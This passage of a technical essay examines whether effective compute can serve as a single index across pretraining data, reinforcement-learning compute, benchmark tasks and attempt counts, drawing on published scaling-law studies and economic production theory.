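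Compute gains do not necessarily multiply, even when the effects on the score are independent. The separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 multiply to 44, but Patel and Han's joint estimate of 1.57-fold a year compounds to only about 15 over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would therefore overstate effective-compute progress about threefold.

The gain of 12.0 also applies only to small runs. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs about 6 billion, so the size of the dataset hardly matters. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 1.8 trillion, but repetition could raise OpenWebText's effective size to at most about 150 billion. At that scale, no amount of compute spent on OpenWebText could match the results of training on a much larger dataset, so the gain would be infinite. But if both datasets are large, the advantage of the more strictly filtered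 one should shrink as runs grow. Patel and Han expect this too. They add that many model improvements matter mainly because they make very large runs possible, a benefit their experiments could not show.

Better data may also change the scaling exponents, which a multiplier on tokens cannot express. In *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition*, Uslu, Whiteson and colleagues (2026) trained models to identify the particles behind sprays of debris in simulated collisions. Without pretraining, the best amount of data grew with compute C as C^0.48, almost as fast as the best number of parameters. After pretraining on a varied mix of collisions that resembled the final task, it grew as C^0.78. With this pretraining, a ten-thousandfold increase in compute would raise the best ratio of data to parameters about 160-fold, whereas without it the ratio would fall by about a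 quarter. The largest of these models had only 10.5 million parameters, and it is unclear whether language models behave the same way.

If Patel and Han are right about the importance of data, much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is improvement in data. Ho and colleagues' multipliers depend on a model's year of publication, so they include every improvement that came with time, including better text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* makes this argument more broadly, pointing to the billions of dollars that developers spend on data and to the growing use of text written by other models. But it also notes that some studies tried to exclude models trained on such text and still found very fast progress.

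The source of past gains affects how long they can continue. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han compared are selections from Common Crawl, and selecting from a fixed archive can yield only limited gains. Further gains of this kind would have to come from new sources or from synthetic text, which their experiments did not cover. Kim and colleagues give a small example using synthetic text. They had a group of eight models generate text, then trained one model, the same size as each of the eight, on that text and the original 200 million tokens. It kept 83% of the group's advantage over the best single model trained on the original text alone. Generating the new text required only compute, so compute replaced data in this case, though in a way that D' does not include.

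## Pretraining compute and reinforcement-learning compute

After pretraining, developers use more compute for reinforcement learning (RL) on automatically scored problems. An index that covers both stages must specify how much RL compute is equivalent to a given amount of pretraining compute. It also requires a single number, such as the pretraining loss, that captures everything about the pretrained model that matters for RL, as the quantity of electricity does for the output of Solow's generators.

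### An S-shaped law

Developers usually judge this kind of RL by the pass rate, the share of attempts that are correct. It cannot exceed 1, so it has to level off somewhere. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to it:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here C is RL compute and R0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate that unlimited RL would approach. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. A and B are unrelated to the coefficients with the same letters in the Chinchilla law.

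The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). Most of them used a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, of which the team held back 1,000 for testing. In the longest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely matched the second half. A power law fitted to the same first half predicted a maximum pass rate of 1.0, but the pass rate leveled off near 0.65.

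### Moved midpoints and raised ceilings

Suppose two RL recipes differ only in their midpoints. The pass rate then depends on compute only through C/C_mid, so halving the midpoint has the same effect as doubling the compute at every scale. A recipe with half the other's midpoint therefore has a compute-equivalent gain of 2, and this constant multiplier fully describes the difference between them.

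If the steepness differs too, the gain depends on scale. With the same starting point and ceiling, it grows as C^(B2/B1 − 1), where C is RL compute and B1 and B2 are the steepness values for the old and new recipes. Pretraining recipes with different exponents behave the same way. When Khatri and colleagues put an older training objective back into their best recipe, the fitted steepness fell from 2.01 to 1.77, which implies that the newer objective's gain grows by 37% with each tenfold increase in RL compute.

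No multiplier can describe a higher ceiling. Solving the curve for compute gives the amount that a reference recipe needs to reach pass rate R:

C_mid × ((R − R0) / (A − R))^(1/B).

The compute needed to reach R grows without limit as R approaches A. Suppose the reference recipe has a ceiling of 0.61 and a steepness of 1.92, and the model starts at 0.30. Reaching 0.55 takes 2.1 times the midpoint compute, reaching 0.60 takes 5.9 times, and reaching 0.609 takes about 20 times. The reference recipe can't reach 0.62 with any amount of compute, so a model trained to 0.62 with a better recipe has no finite effective RL compute on this scale.

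Small errors in the fitted ceiling matter even for scores below it. After repeating one recipe three times, Khatri and colleagues put the margin of error for fitted ceilings at about 0.02. If the true ceiling in the example were 0.63, reaching 0.60 would take 3.3 times the midpoint instead of 5.9, and if it were 0.59, reaching that score would be impossible.

Several changes raised the ceiling in their experiments. The last column of the table follows from the fitted values.

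| Run | Ceiling | Steepness | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Share of possible gain after 10,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main recipe, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 | 93% |
| Longer attempts (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 | 44% |
| Larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 | 46% |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 | 80% |

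Longer attempts and larger batches slow early progress but eventually give a better result. A developer who compares recipes only in short runs would reject both. Khatri and colleagues therefore advise choosing recipes first by the best performance they can reach, and then by their efficiency.

Whether a change raises the ceiling can also depend on the rest of the recipe. In an early version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Removing that component from the finished recipe, or removing most of the others one at a time, mainly reduced efficiency and left the ceiling within the margin of error. Separate gains for the parts of an RL recipe are therefore as hard to define as they were for the parts of the transformer.

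Some of the efficiency gains also apply only to GPU-hours. One of the most useful changes kept the chips from sitting idle between generating attempts and learning from them, and an index that counts FLOP would reflect little of that gain.

The larger model in the table, Scout, is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion parameters for each token. It overtook the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the RL compute. None of the fitted curves for the smaller model reaches Scout's ceiling of 0.71 at any amount of compute. Like repeating text in place of new text, using RL in place of a better pretrained model therefore works only up to a limit.

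The S-shaped law does not give the exchange rate below that limit, because each fit holds the model and the training problems fixed. Interconnects' *How to scale RL*, a commentary on the paper, stresses that the curves compare RL runs from one starting model and are very far from a pretraining scaling law. Khatri and colleagues say the natural next step is a law that includes pretraining compute.

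### Chess models trained through both stages

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models to play chess and varied both pretraining and reinforcement learning (*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*). In chess, researchers can control all the data and check every move with a program, and small models play well enough for differences to show.

They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the moves in human games. The largest training runs used about 52 billion tokens, with four tokens for each move. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train the models to imitate worked examples. These examples listed several possible continuations before giving an answer, so the models learned to write out lines of play before choosing a move. Finally, they trained the models with RL on about 62,000 puzzles, giving a reward only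 if every move of the solution was right.

The team ran RL on differently pretrained versions of models in four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, which gave 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. For each token in RL, it counted ten operations per parameter: two to generate the token, two to evaluate it with a frozen reference model, and six to learn from it.

Most of these runs ended before the pass rate leveled off, so Shen and colleagues replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line in the logarithm of RL compute:

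R = f(L_pt) + g(N, T) × (log C_RL − log C_ref).

R is the pass rate on fairly hard puzzles, L_pt is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters and T is the number of pretraining tokens. Logarithms are base 10, and C_ref is 10²⁰ FLOP. So f is the pass rate after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, and g is the amount each tenfold increase in RL compute adds to it.

The fitted f is 0.031 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85 × L_pt). Lowering the pretraining loss from 0.50 to 0.45 raises f from 24% to 43%. Even at the estimated floor of the loss, 0.412, f is only about 68%, so the gains from pretraining are also limited at this level of RL compute. The function g is a constant plus a multiple of log T and a smaller multiple of log N.

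To test the law, the team left out one run at a time and predicted its whole RL curve from the other 35. The typical error was 1.9 percentage points when they used a loss predicted by a scaling law and 1.0 when they used the measured loss. The error was 4.8 points when they predicted all the runs of the largest size from the smaller ones.

### Whether pretraining loss can replace parameters and tokens

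Leontief's theorem gives a direct test of this law, although Shen and colleagues do not apply it. Pretraining loss can replace N and T only if, at every level of RL compute, the pass rate depends on them through the loss alone. The function f meets this condition by construction. The function g also has to meet it but does not, since its coefficient for tokens is about twice its coefficient for parameters and its contour lines do not match those of the loss.

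The Chinchilla law that Shen and colleagues fitted to their chess models has exponents of 0.401 for parameters and 0.679 for tokens. It implies that a model with half the parameters of one with the best split between parameters and tokens needs about 3.2 times the tokens to reach the same loss. The pass-rate formula gives both models the same pass rate after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL. But the smaller model, which saw more games, gains about 0.6 percentage points more from each tenfold increase in RL compute, so it is about 1.2 points behind at 10¹⁸ FLOP and would be 1.2 points ahead at 10²². The ranking of two models with the same loss can therefore reverse as RL compute grows, which violates weak separability.

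The formula could satisfy the condition at only one level of RL compute, which the team chose when it set C_ref. The failure at other levels is small in practice, because the difference between the two models in the example is no larger than the error in predicting g. That error was between 0.6 and 1.1 points per tenfold increase when the team left out one model size at a time.

The ordering of the runs also suggests that loss is nearly sufficient. Shen and colleagues measured the rank correlation between pretraining loss and pass rate after RL. Its absolute value, which is 1 when one ordering exactly predicts the other, rose from 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL to 0.99 at 10²⁰. Some of this agreement is expected, because pretraining compute varied up to a thousandfold and almost any measure of scale would rank such different models in roughly the right order. A stricter test would compare models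 that have nearly equal losses but were trained on very different numbers of tokens.

The evidence that predicting g requires tokens and parameters separately isn't strong either. On the fairly hard puzzles, the loss alone predicts g reasonably well. It predicts g much less well on an easier set, but the best models were approaching their ceilings there, which reduces their measured gains.

Another result supports using the loss as an index. When the team used the fitted law to split a total budget between pretraining and RL, the best number of pretraining tokens stayed close to the best number for pretraining alone. Planning for RL therefore hardly changed the best balance between parameters and tokens.

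Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a language model of about 1 billion parameters trained mostly on mathematical text. They took 14 versions, pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens, and gave each the same fine-tuning and then RL on mathematics problems. A lower pretraining loss again predicted a higher pass rate after RL, and the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute again rose almost linearly with log T. The pattern therefore also holds outside chess. However, the experiment cannot test weak separability, because the number of parameters was fixed. More tokens always meant a lower loss, so either could have produced the result.

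### The best share of compute for RL

Pretraining and RL compute add up to the total budget. Under homotheticity, the best RL share is therefore the same at every budget, as long as the price of an RL FLOP relative to a pretraining FLOP stays constant.

To find RL's best share of total compute, Shen and colleagues searched their fitted law over 13 model sizes and 260 budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOP, counting a FLOP equally in both stages. That share rose from about 20%, at the budget where the 50-million-parameter model became the best choice, to about 28% for the 680-million-parameter model. The fitted law is therefore not homothetic in the two kinds of compute. The best share also rose with the budget in the measured runs, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model.

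These shares follow because, at the best split, one more FLOP raises the pass rate equally in either stage. The gain from one more FLOP is proportional to the gain from a tenfold increase in that stage's compute, divided by the compute the stage already uses. The ratio of RL to pretraining compute therefore equals the ratio of their gains per tenfold increase. At an RL share of 20%, a tenfold increase in pretraining compute raises the pass rate four times as much as a tenfold increase in RL compute. At 28%, it does so by 2.6 times as much. Shen and colleagues attribute the change to diminishing returns from pretraining, and g also rises as models grow.

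Missing the best share by this much wastes little compute. If the pass rate is roughly logarithmic in each kind of compute near the best split, a developer who keeps RL at 20% when the best share is 28% wastes about 2% of the compute. Keeping it at 5% would waste about 25%. Shen and colleagues likewise found that a range of shares gave almost the same predicted pass rate, although the whole range moved upward as compute grew.

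The drift could still matter over a longer range. The pretraining fit implies that going from 50 million to 680 million parameters takes about 60 times as much pretraining compute. If the ratio of RL to pretraining compute kept growing at the same rate for another six orders of magnitude, RL's best share would be about 63%. An experiment with models of at most 1 billion parameters doesn't justify that extrapolation, but the evidence for a constant share is no better.

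The result also depends on how the models are scored. These shares are best when a model gets one attempt at each puzzle, but with 16 attempts, extra pretraining was often the better use of compute.

### RL on other models

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, studied RL on much larger models. They trained 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. The share of test problems left unsolved fell as a power of RL compute, with an exponent that depends on the number of parameters:

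k(N) = K_max / (1 + N0/N).

The exponent is half its maximum when N equals N0 and three quarters of its maximum when N is three times N0. Larger models therefore learn faster from RL, but the advantage of size levels off, most visibly beyond 32 billion parameters. At small RL budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion-parameter model because the same compute allowed more training steps. A law of the same form also fitted four Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

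Here the gain from RL depended on parameters, whereas in the chess experiments it depended more on tokens. The two findings are compatible because Tan and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes and did not vary the amount of pretraining for a given size. The effect of parameters could therefore be an effect of lower pretraining loss. Of the three experiments, only the one on chess varied parameters and tokens separately.

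Tan and colleagues' law has no ceiling below a perfect score, so it implies that even the smallest model would solve every problem with enough RL compute, and that RL could replace any amount of pretraining. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law of the same form, with a ceiling of 1.0, to the first half of their longest run and found it to be wrong. Tan and colleagues' formula may describe the rising part of the curve well, but the S-shaped law is a better guide to how far RL can substitute for pretraining.

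RL compute is an index of several inputs, including the number of problems, the number of attempts at each and the length of the attempts. According to *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), the best number of attempts per problem rises with the compute budget and then levels off at a point that depends on the model's capacity, the number of problems and their difficulty. If the best mix of RL inputs depends on the pretrained model, the RL inputs are not weakly separable from pretraining either. The effect may be modest, since the curve hardly changed when Khatri and colleagues varied the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32 with the total per batch fixed.

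In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) used RL without any pretraining to train agents to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They scored the agents with an Elo rating, which measures how often one agent outscores another. The rating rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, and the fitted line extended fairly well to 100 times more compute. In both games, the best model size grew roughly as C^0.44, where C is compute. The remaining compute went into game experience, which therefore grew as about C^0.56, so the best proportions changed only slowly.

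Within that trend, the best model size in Craftax briefly fell as compute grew. A larger network was better at 10¹⁴ FLOP, a smaller one at 3 × 10¹⁴, and the larger one again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the agents were giving up fighting for a more rewarding skill, entering a dungeon. This switch does not require a larger network, so the agents gain more from the extra experience that a smaller one allows for the same compute. Economists call an input inferior if a producer uses less of it as output grows, and a homothetic production function has no inferior inputs. Zheng and colleagues doubt that one scaling law can cover every RL environment. Language models begin RL with far more knowledge than these agents, so the reversal may not occur in them.

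### Ord's estimate for frontier models

For the largest models, outsiders have only the charts that companies publish. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, from late 2025, uses charts for OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 to estimate how much RL compute improves performance. For o1, using 100 times as much RL compute raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 33% to 66%. Letting the finished model use 100 times as much compute to reason raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The o3 chart extends the RL curve, showing a rise from 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold. Ord concludes that to produce the same gain, RL compute must grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as the compute used for reasoning.

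To compare RL with pretraining, Ord uses two earlier studies, which estimated that 1,000 times as much reasoning compute is worth about 100 times as much training compute. A hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, roughly the step from one GPT model to the next up to GPT-4, would then be worth a millionfold increase in RL compute. Ord presents this comparison as an educated guess. It is the weakest part of the estimate because it combines results from different systems, including programs that play board games.

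Ord calls this scaling "breathtakingly inefficient", but it does not mean that developers should avoid RL. On Ord's figures, ten times the pretraining is worth three times as much as ten times the RL. If the two gains add, capability is proportional to

3 × log C_pt + log C_RL,

where C_pt is pretraining compute. This is the logarithmic case of Bergson's law, so it is homothetic, and RL's best share is one quarter at every budget. That lies between the 20% and 28% from the chess experiments. The agreement may be a coincidence, given how different the models and methods are, but Ord's pessimistic figures are at least compatible with spending a large part of the budget on RL.

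Ord relates the poor scaling to how little information RL provides. Per FLOP, a right-or-wrong score for a long attempt provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information as predicting text. But a constant disadvantage cannot make the slope shallower. On a logarithmic scale, it shifts the whole curve sideways by four orders of magnitude and leaves the gain from each further tenfold increase in compute unchanged. The slope becomes shallower only if the information RL provides per FLOP declines during training.

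Longer attempts could cause such a decline. Suppose the length of each attempt grows in proportion to the number of attempts already made. Total compute then grows as the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many attempts. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of attempts, each tenfold increase in compute raises it half as much as it would if attempts stayed the same length. This would explain much of the threefold gap between RL and pretraining. A developer could limit the length of attempts, but in Khatri and colleagues' experiments the shorter limit also lowered the ceiling.

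A shortage of problems could also flatten the curve. While RL was cheap, developers could increase its compute much faster than their supply of good problems. As RL becomes expensive, spending on new problems becomes a better use of money than spending on more compute, and the curve may steepen again. Tan and colleagues found that, with the total amount of training fixed, repeating a set of problems up to 25 times did no significant harm, but repeating it 100 times led to overfitting.

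The slope also depends on whether the recipe stays the same. With Khatri and colleagues' main recipe, about four times the compute takes a model from 20% to 80% of its possible gain, after which progress nearly stops. But OpenAI's scores rose steadily over four orders of magnitude of compute. The company could have produced this rise by repeatedly improving its recipe and training problems, giving a series of S-shaped curves with ever higher ceilings. If so, the charts combine the effects of compute and better methods, and extra compute with a fixed recipe would be worth even less than Ord estimates.

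### Why early RL was so cheap

Epoch AI argues that, once a model has strong pretraining, a FLOP of RL raises capability far more than a further FLOP of pretraining. This seems to contradict Ord. But Epoch AI is comparing single FLOP, and Ord is comparing tenfold increases. With the logarithmic formula above, one RL FLOP is worth

(1/3) × C_pt / C_RL

pretraining FLOP. When RL compute is 1% of pretraining compute, one RL FLOP replaces 33 pretraining FLOP. At 10%, it replaces about 3. When the two amounts are equal, it replaces a third of one.

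The best-known example is the step from OpenAI's GPT-4o to o1-high, a version of o1 that reasons at length. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. By the refitted Chinchilla law, 10% more pretraining compute would have cut the reducible loss by less than 2%, so an index that adds the FLOP of both stages would reflect almost none of the improvement.

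The comparison exaggerates the effect of RL compute alone. OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 started from GPT-4o, and o1-high also reasons for much longer before it answers. Ord attributes most of the gain in the first reasoning models to longer reasoning, which RL made useful.

Early RL also added little to the cost of training. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in RL compute raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute, or by about 9%. Once RL and pretraining use equal amounts of compute, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord cites an xAI chart suggesting that Grok 4 had reached equal amounts by July 2025. By Ord's figures, RL's best share of training compute is less than half, unless RL teaches skills that no amount of pretraining would.

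Any fixed weight for RL compute therefore goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, under the logarithmic formula, the value of an RL FLOP measured in pretraining FLOP falls to about a sixth of its initial level in four months.

The ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute is uncertain even for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developer published many details. Khatri and colleagues estimate it at 3.75%, and Epoch AI estimates it at 20%. The model scored 10% on the 2024 AIME problems before RL and 71% after 8,000 RL steps. With Ord's figures, the last RL FLOP was worth about nine pretraining FLOP under the 3.75% estimate and fewer than two under the 20% estimate.

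## Tasks and inference budgets outside the index

Each exchange rate in the earlier sections came from one measure of success, such as pretraining loss or the pass rate on one set of problems. But people use models for many tasks and choose how much compute to spend on each answer, and an index of training inputs includes neither the task nor the compute spent on answers.

One index h works for every task only if each task's score is an increasing function of h, though the function can differ between tasks. The function's slope multiplies every input's effect by the same factor, so it cancels out of the exchange rates between inputs. All tasks must therefore have the same exchange rates and the same curves of equal output.

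### A common factor in benchmark scores

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) measured how strongly the scores correlate across 77 pretrained models from 21 families, which are sets of models of different sizes that share a training recipe. The tests covered knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills.

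They then calculated the principal components of the scores. The first component is the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, and each later component captures as much as possible of what remains. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first is close to an average of all the tests, the second emphasizes mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming.

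Within each model family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of pretraining compute. The components also predicted results on more complex tasks. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent on tasks that take many steps. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that these predictions are more accurate than predictions from compute or parameter counts.

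Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, go further and give each model a single capability number. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

σ(a × (c − d)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The team fitted this formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible pairs. Because many models took several of the tests, the fit can compare two models that have no test in common.

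In this formula, every score is an increasing function of the same number, as a shared index requires. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it explains an average of 81% of the variation in scores. But Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Burnham separately analyzed nearly the same data and found a second component, which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, and named it "Claudiness".

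### From capability scores to yearly efficiency gains

To estimate algorithmic progress, Ho, Denain and colleagues assume that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute C:

c = s × ln C + b.

The slope s is the effect of compute, and b is the quality of the recipe. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/s). The slope was estimated from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, then used to calculate b for other models. With the average slope of 0.168 and a yearly rise in b of 0.297, the factor is about 6 per year.

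| Family used for the slope | Slope s | Yearly efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold |

The full range, including statistical uncertainty, is 1 to 50. These figures are based on the most capable models over time. Using the models with the highest b instead gives a central estimate of 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

The calculation assumes that the slope s is the same for every recipe, so that the gain does not depend on scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues say they had too little data to test this. If the slopes differ, the gain changes with scale, as it does for pretraining recipes with different exponents. Taken literally, the fitted slopes of LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 imply that the newer recipe's advantage shrinks by 60% with each tenfold increase in compute. The team is suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 slope but had no strong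 reason to leave it out.

The quality term b also includes the effects of everything that training compute does not measure, including the inference budget. Every model that set a new capability record in the data after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Some of the measured progress in algorithms therefore comes from letting models reason for longer.

### Why correlated scores do not prove separability

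Suppose the score on a knowledge test is 2 ln N + ln D, and the score on a coding test is ln N + 2 ln D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Adding 1% more parameters raises the knowledge score as much as adding 2% more tokens, but raises the coding score only as much as adding 0.5% more tokens. These exchange rates differ fourfold, so no single index of N and D can predict both scores.

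Now suppose every developer trains on 20 tokens per parameter. Both scores then rise by 3 whenever ln N rises by 1, so they are perfectly correlated and a single principal component explains all the variation. This correlation comes from the developers' choices and can't be used to infer exchange rates.

Some variation in the ratio of parameters (N) to tokens (D) does little to reveal differences in exchange rates. Both scores contain the term 1.5 × ln(N × D) and differ only in whether 0.5 × ln(N/D) is added or subtracted. If the ratio varied as widely as compute on a logarithmic scale, and independently of it, the first component would still explain 90% of the variation in the scores. Ruan and colleagues found that it explained 80%, which is therefore compatible with large differences in exchange rates.

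The same problem affects algorithms, because newer models usually have both better recipes and more compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues reduced this problem by estimating the slope only within families that share a recipe. But Meta trained all the LLaMA 2 models on the same 2 trillion tokens, so the slope for that family measures the value of extra parameters with data held fixed. This may differ from the value of extra compute split well between parameters and data.

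Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, criticize earlier work, including that of Ruan and colleagues, for assuming that parameters and tokens affect benchmark scores only through total FLOP. A fit that assumes compute is a valid index cannot test whether it is. They replaced this assumption with a production function from economics, the translog:

skill = family constant + β1 × ln N + β2 × ln D + β3 × ln N × ln D.

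Each skill has its own coefficients, so the exchange rates can differ from skill to skill. The family constant measures how efficiently a recipe turns parameters and tokens into that skill.

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) fitted a statistical model with the same production function to the scores of 285 language models on 12 benchmarks. The version with four skills scored best on a statistical criterion that penalizes extra complexity. The fit improved sharply from one skill to three, then leveled off after four. The paper defined each skill by one benchmark. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's coefficients at 1 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, where the interaction term is zero.

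| Skill and benchmark | β1 (parameters) | β2 (tokens) | Extra tokens that match 1% more parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.432 | 0.774 | 0.6% |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 0.190 | 0.324 | 0.6% |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 0.840 | 0.384 | 2.2% |
| Logic and language (BBH) | 0.656 | 0.445 | 1.5% |

Extra parameters are worth almost four times as many tokens for common sense as for mathematics. Cai and colleagues' optimal allocations are much less credible than the direction of this difference. At 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, their formula gives 180 million parameters and 15 trillion tokens for mathematics, but 18 billion parameters and 150 billion tokens for common sense. The formula lacks a strong interaction term, so it is close to a product of powers, which has no best split between the inputs. The allocations therefore fall at the limits that the team set.

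Even the direction is uncertain, because these models were not part of a controlled experiment. The data set has fewer than two models per family on average, so the coefficients depend heavily on comparisons between families. If developers who used more tokens also chose more mathematical text, the coefficient for tokens would include some of the benefit of that text.

### Experiments with knowledge and code

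An experiment that varies parameters and tokens separately avoids this problem. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. At each budget, they varied the split between parameters and tokens and found the number of parameters that gave the lowest loss on the correct answers to each test. They looked for patterns on one group of tests, then checked them on a second group.

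Questions about factual knowledge favored more parameters, while code favored more tokens, so the exchange rate between parameters and tokens depends on the skill. At the best split for code, 1% more parameters helps code exactly as much as 1% more tokens, but it helps knowledge more than 1% more tokens would.

The mix of training text could have caused the difference, since about 58% of it was rich in facts and only 20% was code. To check, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues repeated the experiment with different proportions at the smallest budget. For each skill, the best model had more parameters when that skill's share of the text rose. But when the two skills had equal shares, knowledge still needed more parameters than code. The team suggests that facts are harder to compress than code, so a model needs more capacity to store them. They lacked the resources to repeat this check at larger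 budgets.

The choice of test text also affected the recommended model size. At the smallest budget, with the original mix of training text, the best number of parameters differed by more than 30% between web-page and code test sets. With other mixes, the difference reached almost 50%. At the three largest budgets, it was smaller but still above 10%.

These differences waste little compute if developers stay near the best split. A 30% error in the number of parameters changes the ratio of tokens to parameters by a factor of about 1.7. This wastes about 2% of the compute under the effective-share formula for pretraining, with an exponent of 0.36, and a 50% error wastes about 6%. Pretraining compute can therefore be a good approximate index for both skills even though their exchange rates differ.

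The approximation is worse for overtrained models. Suppose the optimal parameter counts for knowledge and code differ by 30%, and a developer uses a tokens-per-parameter ratio ten times the midpoint between the two optimal ratios. By the same formula, 69% of the compute is effective for code but only 56% for knowledge. A heavily overtrained model can then match a well-balanced one on code but do worse on factual questions. This calculation assumes that both skills have the same exponent as the general pretraining loss, which the experiment did not establish.

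### Recipes with a different gain on every task

Giving a recipe a single multiplier also requires all benchmarks to share the index h. If switching recipes has the same effect on h as multiplying compute by m, the compute-equivalent gain is m on every benchmark. The survey by Davidson and colleagues contains clear exceptions. For example, fine-tuning a model on carefully cleaned scientific and mathematical text had a gain of about 5 on science and engineering benchmarks but more than 67 on mathematics.

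Combining this fine-tuning with majority voting, in which the model writes many solutions and submits the most common answer, gave gains above 6 on two science and engineering benchmarks and above 2,000 on two mathematics benchmarks. Voting used at least 16 times the usual inference compute on the science and engineering benchmarks and at least 64 times on the mathematics benchmarks, so the gains differ in inference budget as well as task. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other researchers' papers and do not have high confidence in each individual estimate.

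Tools can have similarly uneven effects. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that can use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outperformed GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had about 20 times as much training compute. On question answering, Davidson and colleagues could show only that Toolformer outperformed a model with about seven times its training compute.

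In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Larsen objects that AI companies' safety policies used effective compute without specifying a task. Anthropic's definition suggested tracking a measure such as the loss on test text. But step-by-step reasoning and software that helps a model carry out tasks can greatly improve results without improving that loss, so an index based on the loss leaves out those gains. OpenAI's policy called for new safety tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, but did not define the term.

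### One attempt or sixteen

A user can often give a model several attempts at a problem. Researchers call the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds pass@k. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, this chance is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass@1 matters to a user who has to rely on the first answer, while pass@16 matters when a checker, such as a program's test suite, can pick out a correct answer from 16 attempts.

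In the chess experiments, the measured benefit of RL depended on whether performance was scored by pass@1 or pass@16. Shen and colleagues found that RL improved pass@1 in every run. For all but the smallest model size (20 million parameters), pass@16 stayed almost flat or fell slightly during RL. Using compute for more pretraining often raised pass@16 more than using the same amount for RL.

The effect of RL on individual moves explains why. On easy puzzles, RL mainly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes made correct moves more likely when the model had given them a probability below 5%, but it also strengthened wrong moves. Extra attempts help most when the model keeps some chance of finding the answer, and strengthening a wrong move reduces that chance.

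An invented test with one easy and one hard puzzle illustrates how the ranking can reverse.

| Model | Chance per attempt, easy puzzle | Chance per attempt, hard puzzle | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 10% | 30% | 91% |
| With more pretraining | 55% | 15% | 35% | 96% |
| With more RL | 96% | 2% | 49% | 64% |

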